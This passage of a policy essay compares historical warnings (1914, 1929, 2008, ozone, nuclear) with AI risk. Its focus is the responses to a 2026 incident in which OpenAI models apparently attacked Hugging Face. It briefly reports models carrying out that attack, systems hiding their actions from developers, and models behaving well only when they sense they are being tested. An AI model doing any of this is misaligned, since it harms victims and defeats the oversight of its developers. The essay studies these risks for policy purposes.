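The state laws are the clearest case of earlier preparation. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law will be the first to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in the month of the break-in, but a bill usually takes months to reach the governor. Legislators in three states had therefore believed and acted on other evidence before any AI system caused a public emergency of this kind.

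OpenAI's own response disrupted its work the most. It stopped part of its training, moved staff to security and alignment, and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable models when they use tools in training and tests. In late August its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that a week after the disclosure he was in Washington asking for the quick release of his company's latest model, which had taken part in the attack.

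The break-in also tested the kind of advance commitment that Karnofsky proposed. OpenAI had promised in its safety framework that if a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Newton reports that safety experts thought the attack showed that level of ability. When he asked OpenAI whether it agreed, the company did not answer, though it told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review. OpenAI paused some training, so the promise may have had some effect, but the company could decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

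A Democrat and a Republican in Congress presented the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would make large AI companies report incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. OpenAI did not publish its technical report for another five weeks, so the bill can hardly have been a response to a careful study of the break-in. Klonick objects that a shutdown switch addresses the problem as OpenAI described it, a machine too powerful to contain. Klonick thinks the evidence pointed instead to a company that cut corners, so Congress should require independent audits of testing and make developers pay for harm to others. Klonick adds that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover systems that a developer uses only internally, and this attack began in such a system.

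Nvidia and more than forty other organizations drew a different lesson and formed an alliance that promised to develop and share open AI tools for defenders. Hugging Face had defended itself with Chinese models because it couldn't use the leading American ones, whose developers had been made by the Trump administration to limit what they could do in cybersecurity. Newton regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort for open models, whose makers already feared new limits. Sceptics had predicted that incidents would be used to argue for spreading AI further. Still, the complaint about the limits was reasonable, because a rule meant to stop attackers had hindered a victim.

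California's suit is closer to what Klonick wanted. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California Sues OpenAI* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court will have to judge what OpenAI could have foreseen, already knowing what happened. Fischhoff's students found it hard to ignore a known outcome, but the court will also have evidence from before the break-in, including what the internal team saw in May. The suit has only just begun, so it is too early to say whether it will make other developers more careful.

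### The developers ask for limits

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

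The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it was about AI systems that do AI research, which had already worried people in the industry. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic had warned on 4 June that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. The break-in may have persuaded more people to sign the letter, but it did not create the demand.

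On 4 September the legislators behind the three state laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing their work, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that eight days later the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, a White House adviser, asked why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down. It is a fair question, since nothing stops a company from training its next model later. One possible answer, from Tan's model of a race, is that a company that stops alone may hand the prize to a rival. But by mid-September all four had said publicly that they wanted to go slower, so each had less reason to assume that the others would refuse.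 They still had no way to check one another, and other developers, including those in China, had made no such promise.

At the start of December the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarizes what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed:

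- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to independent audits, with outside evaluators working inside the company.
- They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.
- The government could block training or releases.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The objection has some merit, because large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones. But a warning can be true even if the people giving it stand to gain from it. Moltke, for example, wanted a larger army and was still right that the next war would be long.

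OpenAI's experience suggests that, of the measures Amodei proposes, evaluators inside the company would matter more than a waiting period. The first agent's note on 12 May came exactly 60 days before the break-in on 11 July, which is as long as the shortest wait he proposes. In that time OpenAI's staff saw some of the evidence but did not connect it. More time would probably have helped only if someone had been responsible for looking.

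The federal government has so far resisted. President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that in September neither he nor Congress was in a hurry to act on the companies' request. By late October, officials and lawmakers had come to see the industry's leaders as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

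The administration has acted on the danger of people misusing AI, but has done much less about the danger of developers losing control of it. In June, before the break-in, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and persuaded OpenAI to delay the release of one of the two models that later attacked Hugging Face. Delaying a release does not prevent a model from misbehaving in its developer's own tests.

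### What the public already thought

If the break-in had shocked the public, opinion should have moved afterwards. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 65 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. In another on 25–27 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, 63 percent did. The July poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the June poll was about as precise, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2), so opinion could have shifted slightly in either direction, but a large jump is very unlikely.

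Polls from before and after the break-in show similar levels of alarm when people who were unsure are left out. YouGov's poll of 9–11 May put the share at 71 percent, and the three answers it reported added up to 100 percent. The July share was 63 percent, but those results included people who were unsure. Without them, the July share is also 71 percent (63/(63 + 24 + 2) ≈ 0.71).

In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. People who had given that answer could not show more alarm by repeating it, so the question is a poor test of whether the break-in made worried people more worried. Other surveys do show feelings hardening. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who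 described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in the summer of 2026. That rise took nearly two years, though, and many of those people may have been angry about jobs.

In September, after the companies had endorsed a slowdown, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten respondents wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

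The public has therefore noticed the danger, and much of the public believes it is real. People openly tell pollsters that they are worried, unlike people in a smoke-filled room who all look calm. Their concern has not yet led to federal law, partly because voters who distrust both parties on AI cannot easily reward either for acting.

### What interest rates say about AI

Investors also give opinions on AI, through the prices they pay. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world, whether for better or worse. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people save, borrowers have to pay more. A simple version of the theory is:

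r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and g is the growth of consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1, growth at 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. It doubles to 6 percent if investors expect either growth of 5 percent or a 3 percent yearly chance of extinction.

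At the end of 2022 the American government could borrow for thirty years at only about 1.6 percent above inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors did not think AI was likely to bring either explosive growth or extinction within those thirty years.

Low rates are good evidence that investors did not think such an outcome probable, but they are also consistent with a smaller fear. A 10 percent chance of extinction within thirty years would add only about 0.35 of a percentage point to the thirty-year rate (−ln 0.9 / 30 ≈ 0.0035). The same rate rose by more than 1.5 points during 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, so nobody could have detected an effect that small. A 50 percent chance would add about 2.3 points, which would be much harder to miss. British bond prices had the same limitation in July 1914, when investors could have had a substantial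 fear of war without prices moving much.

Betting on extinction is also difficult. An investor who is right will not be alive to collect, so he can benefit only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand. A pension fund cannot do that, and few people who manage large sums would be willing to.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied changes in interest rates rather than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) measured how American bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, though they should have risen if each release had made investors expect a transformed world. In a simple model like the one above, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or an age of plenty were less likely.

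Few major releases occurred in those two years, and other news also moves bond yields, so a few unusual weeks could affect the average. A fall in yields could also mean either that investors had become less afraid or that they had become less hopeful. Still, although investors noticed the releases, the fall in long-term yields gives no support to the idea that they grew more alarmed about a catastrophe with each new model.

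Those results don't show how investors reacted to the events of July 2026. Someone could measure how yields moved after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, but that would be only one observation, and it would be very hard to separate the effect of the break-in from that of other news that week.

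## Whether these crises are a fair comparison for AI

Before the First World War, the crash of 1929 and the crisis of 2008, some people had good evidence of danger, but nobody prevented the disaster. These three cases suggest that people might also fail to prevent an AI catastrophe despite warnings, but they can't show that such a failure is likely. That depends on how often people respond well to warnings, and these crises are famous because they ended badly.

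Suppose 100 dangers gave some warning and people dealt with 90 of them. A historian who studied only the ten disasters would find that the warnings had failed every time. She would find the same thing if people had dealt with only ten of the dangers and she studied the 90 disasters. To tell these two cases apart, she would also have to study warnings that worked.

### Warnings that people heeded

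AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve events that campaigners used to argue for new rules on other technologies. The table shows half of them.

| Event | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee syphilis study, revealed in 1972 | Researchers left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades | A 1974 law led to ethics boards for research on people |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter safety rules, and no new American plants for decades |
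| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths and perhaps 9,000 later ones, a disputed figure | Italy closed its plants, and governments agreed two treaties on nuclear emergencies |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Lasting damage to Alaskan wildlife | A 1990 law phased in double hulls for tankers |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | Helped to turn Europeans against genetically modified food |
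| COVID-19, possibly from a laboratory, 2019 | Millions of deaths | No significant change in policy on risky virus research |

By a rough count, ten of the twelve events contributed to a clear change in policy. But this list also has a selection problem, in the opposite direction. AI Impacts was looking for events that had shaped an industry for decades, so it was unlikely to include scares that changed nothing. It is also less confident about the events it did not study in depth. A fair estimate would need a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out, like the one Greenwood and colleagues compiled for credit booms.

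The list is more useful for asking why people responded. The amount of harm doesn't explain it, since Dolly harmed nobody and COVID-19 killed millions. Relevance doesn't explain it either. Mad cow disease helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, although it had little to do with them and spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal. Some events mainly strengthened a trend that had already begun. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the United States had set up a new nuclear regulator and companies had cancelled many planned plants. The accident therefore probably did less to stop nuclear construction than the LessWrong user lc suggested.

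Most of these responses also came after people had suffered the harm, and aimed to keep it from happening again. Ethics boards came too late for the men in the Tuskegee study, but they could protect later patients. People can't learn this way from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### Acting on a theory

The treaty to protect the ozone layer is a better test, because governments agreed to it before most of the expected harm had occurred. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. Other scientists had recently suggested that chlorine could destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs.

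Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, stresses in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* how little proof there was that CFCs were destroying ozone when the treaty was signed. Thirty years of measurements had found no meaningful loss of ozone outside the polar regions, and computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. In 1985 British scientists had reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. But most scientists treated this "ozone hole" as an anomaly, because it didn't fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Firm evidence that CFCs were to blame came only in March 1988, six months after the signing, and the damage turned out to be worse than the models had predicted.

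IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, by contrast, describes the discovery of the ozone hole as a spur to the treaty, and the timing supports this. An earlier convention, from 1985, covered only research, cooperation and monitoring, but two years later governments accepted actual limits. The hole could alarm ministers and voters before scientists had explained it. Still, the US Congress passed a law in 1977 letting regulators act against any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. So at least one government was prepared to act on the theory eight years before anyone reported a hole.

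About 150 scientists of various nationalities also helped by spending more than a year on a joint assessment, which gave the negotiators an agreed set of facts. In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs helped further by accepting international controls. European manufacturers resisted for longer, and Benedick recalls finding an official European negotiating instruction written on a French chemical company's letterhead.

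The treaty also made it profitable to invent substitutes, since companies now knew that the market for CFCs would shrink. AT&T soon announced a citrus-based replacement for the CFCs used to clean circuit boards. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives had been making regulation easier long before the signing. If so, governments heeded the warning partly because doing so had become cheap.

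This fits the model of Tan, who doubts that a "Chernobyl moment" would slow an AI race unless it changed what the competitors stood to gain. A chemical company with a good substitute could profit from a ban on CFCs, but mortgage lenders in 2005 had no equally profitable substitute for risky loans. AI developers could monitor their models more closely and still sell them, but if they agree not to build a more powerful model, they have nothing to sell in its place. The ozone treaty is therefore a more encouraging precedent for safety rules than for a slowdown.

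The ozone case is also a poor precedent for waiting until something visibly fails. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, before it had any detectable effect on ozone. Then the ozone collapsed every spring. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, banning them at that point could not have reversed the damage quickly.

### What investors learned from 1914

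Another objection is that people learn from disasters. The First World War surprised London investors, but they were much quicker to see the Second coming. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) reports that German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. French bonds began to slide in 1935, before German troops reoccupied the Rhineland in March 1936. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms manufacturer, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936, and by early 1938 money was leaving London.

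Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, was less worried. In April 1935 he called war "as remote as the Millennium". In the autumn of 1936 he secretly told officials to prepare a "war book", though he described it as a precaution against an unlikely emergency.

Bond prices in the 1930s reflected more than fear of war. The world was recovering from the Depression, many governments had stopped paying their debts or restricted the movement of money, and German borrowers were already partly in default, so an investor could have sold German bonds in 1933 without expecting a war. But Ferguson also finds that the pound fell against the dollar and gold rose in price during 1938, and that the Munich agreement that September, which was supposed to secure peace, interrupted these trends only briefly. Together, these price changes are good evidence that many investors feared war at least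 a year before it began.

Investors' foresight did not prevent the Second World War, because they did not make foreign policy. By moving their money, they also drained the Bank of England's reserves, which the government had hoped to preserve in case it had to fight. Governments had learned from 1914 too, but memories of the First World War were one argument for making concessions to Hitler, because British voters did not seem ready for another war.

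The lesson was unreliable even as a guide to self-protection. American shares had been an excellent investment during the First World War, so a careful student of history would have bought them again in 1939. By May 1945 they had risen only 6 percent in pounds, while British shares had risen 63 percent.

### Lessons that fade or do not fit

Ferguson suggests, more tentatively, that investors learn only from fairly recent events, and that a world war stops affecting their behaviour after about 25 years, roughly the length of a career. In 2008 the heads of five large American banks had worked in finance for an average of just under 25½ years, so few people in charge had first-hand experience of earlier financial events.

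The economists Barry Eichengreen and Hélène Rey commented on the paper. Eichengreen supported the general idea with research on "disaster myopia", the tendency to take the risk of a disaster less seriously the longer ago the last one happened. He added that competition can spread the error, because lenders who remember the danger lose business to those who don't. Rey was less convinced, objecting that Ferguson had only four cases (the two world wars, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis) and that each showed something different. Calm investors may have forgotten about war or may have judged correctly that none was coming.

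The financial crises only partly support the idea that people miss warning signs because they don't remember an earlier crisis. By 2005 hardly any working bankers remembered the Depression. But forecasters in 1930 remembered the slump of 1920–21 well, and it misled them into expecting a quick recovery, so remembering a recent crisis helps only if the next one resembles it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is closer to the fears about AI, because it threatened destruction on a scale nobody had experienced. President Kennedy spoke of 200 million deaths. The Dow fell 1.85 percent on 22 October, as rumours spread before he announced the crisis, and another 2 percent the next day. Ferguson thinks investors barely reacted because they could neither calculate the effects of a nuclear war nor protect themselves against it. Rey doubts this, because people who expect the world to end should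 start spending their savings. A fall of less than 4 percent doesn't show who is right, because investors would have kept their shares whether they were resigned to a war or confident of avoiding one.

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so developers and governments have to learn from theory and from smaller incidents. The ozone treaty shows that governments can sometimes act on theory. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face provide some experience, but mostly of the kind of failure that occurred, and much less of systems that hide their actions from their developers. AI systems also change so quickly that these lessons are more likely to go out of date than to be forgotten.

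### How AI differs from war and finance

In some respects, AI warnings should be easier to use than those before the earlier crises. Austria-Hungary drew up its ultimatum to Serbia in secret, whereas the leading AI developers warn about their own products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this openness with the record of the tobacco industry, where one executive wrote "Doubt is our product." It cites Google's announcement that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed the company's early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. But developers choose much of what they disclose. On a 2024 transparency index, the major ones averaged only 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks.

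Researchers can also test an AI model as often as they like, whereas nobody could replay July 1914 with a different foreign minister in Vienna. Tests are less reassuring, however, if a model can tell that it is being tested, and Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models often can. Mortgage borrowers, by contrast, did not become more likely to pay because an analyst was studying their loans. An AI system that behaved well only during tests could leave even careful observers with no warning sign.

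Another disadvantage is that safety measures can take years to adopt. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the American government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. In 1984, 65 percent of Americans polled still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. The ozone treaty was signed 13 years after Molina and Rowland published their theory, which is more than twice the time that has passed since GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

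AI also resembles 1914 more than 1929 in how little people can do to protect themselves. An investor who feared a crash could sell, but individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society, and one country's rules don't stop developers elsewhere. People who believe a warning therefore have to persuade others before it can do much good.

Finally, wars and financial panics depend partly on what people expect. A government that expects an attack may mobilize its army, which gives its neighbours a reason to mobilize theirs. Similarly, a false rumour that a sound bank is failing can make it fail. Suppose the bank keeps $20 in cash for every $100 of deposits. If the rumour leads customers to withdraw $30, the bank has to raise the other $10 by selling loans in a hurry, perhaps at a ruinous loss. Officials in 1929 and 2007 therefore had a legitimate reason to sound calmer than they felt.

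A central banker may keep quiet about a looming crisis for fear that a public warning will bring it on. This excuse is much weaker for a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in an AI model, because warning about the model does not make it more dangerous, just as warnings about CFCs did not destroy ozone. A warning can still do harm indirectly if it speeds up a race between developers.

### What an imperfect precedent can teach

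Many researchers compare AI with nuclear technology, so they have already argued at length about whether one historical case can guide AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison. Several include the caveats that the nuclear age happened only once, the surviving record may be biased, and nobody can find out what would have happened if people had chosen differently. The two technologies also differ in important ways. Private companies lead AI development, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and people don't agree about AI's dangers as they did about nuclear dangers after the bombing of Hiroshima.

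Hatz argues that a comparison can still be useful because it can show what to avoid and why a familiar policy would fail in new conditions. After Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed handing control of dangerous nuclear materials to an international body. The United States presented a version of this idea, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it, on one account because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. People had seen what the weapon could do and broadly agreed that it was dangerous, but that wasn't enough to produce a treaty. The same suspicion could defeat an AI slowdown proposed by the leading companies or countries.

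The California report uses history more carefully than most. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when a different policy could have changed the outcome, and they relied partly on documents written at the time. They included successes, such as seat belts and building codes, and said where each comparison with AI fails. They also said they were not accusing AI companies of having the tobacco industry's motives. But they chose their cases to illustrate principles for policymakers, so the cases can't show how often early action works.

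One of those cases is a warning shot from the early internet. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The press covered it heavily, and a court convicted Morris under a recent computer fraud law. Researchers had been describing the weaknesses of such systems since at least 1976, but policymakers treated the incident as one man's offence and left most of the weaknesses in place. These were much harder to remove by the time the internet had become a commercial network with many owners.
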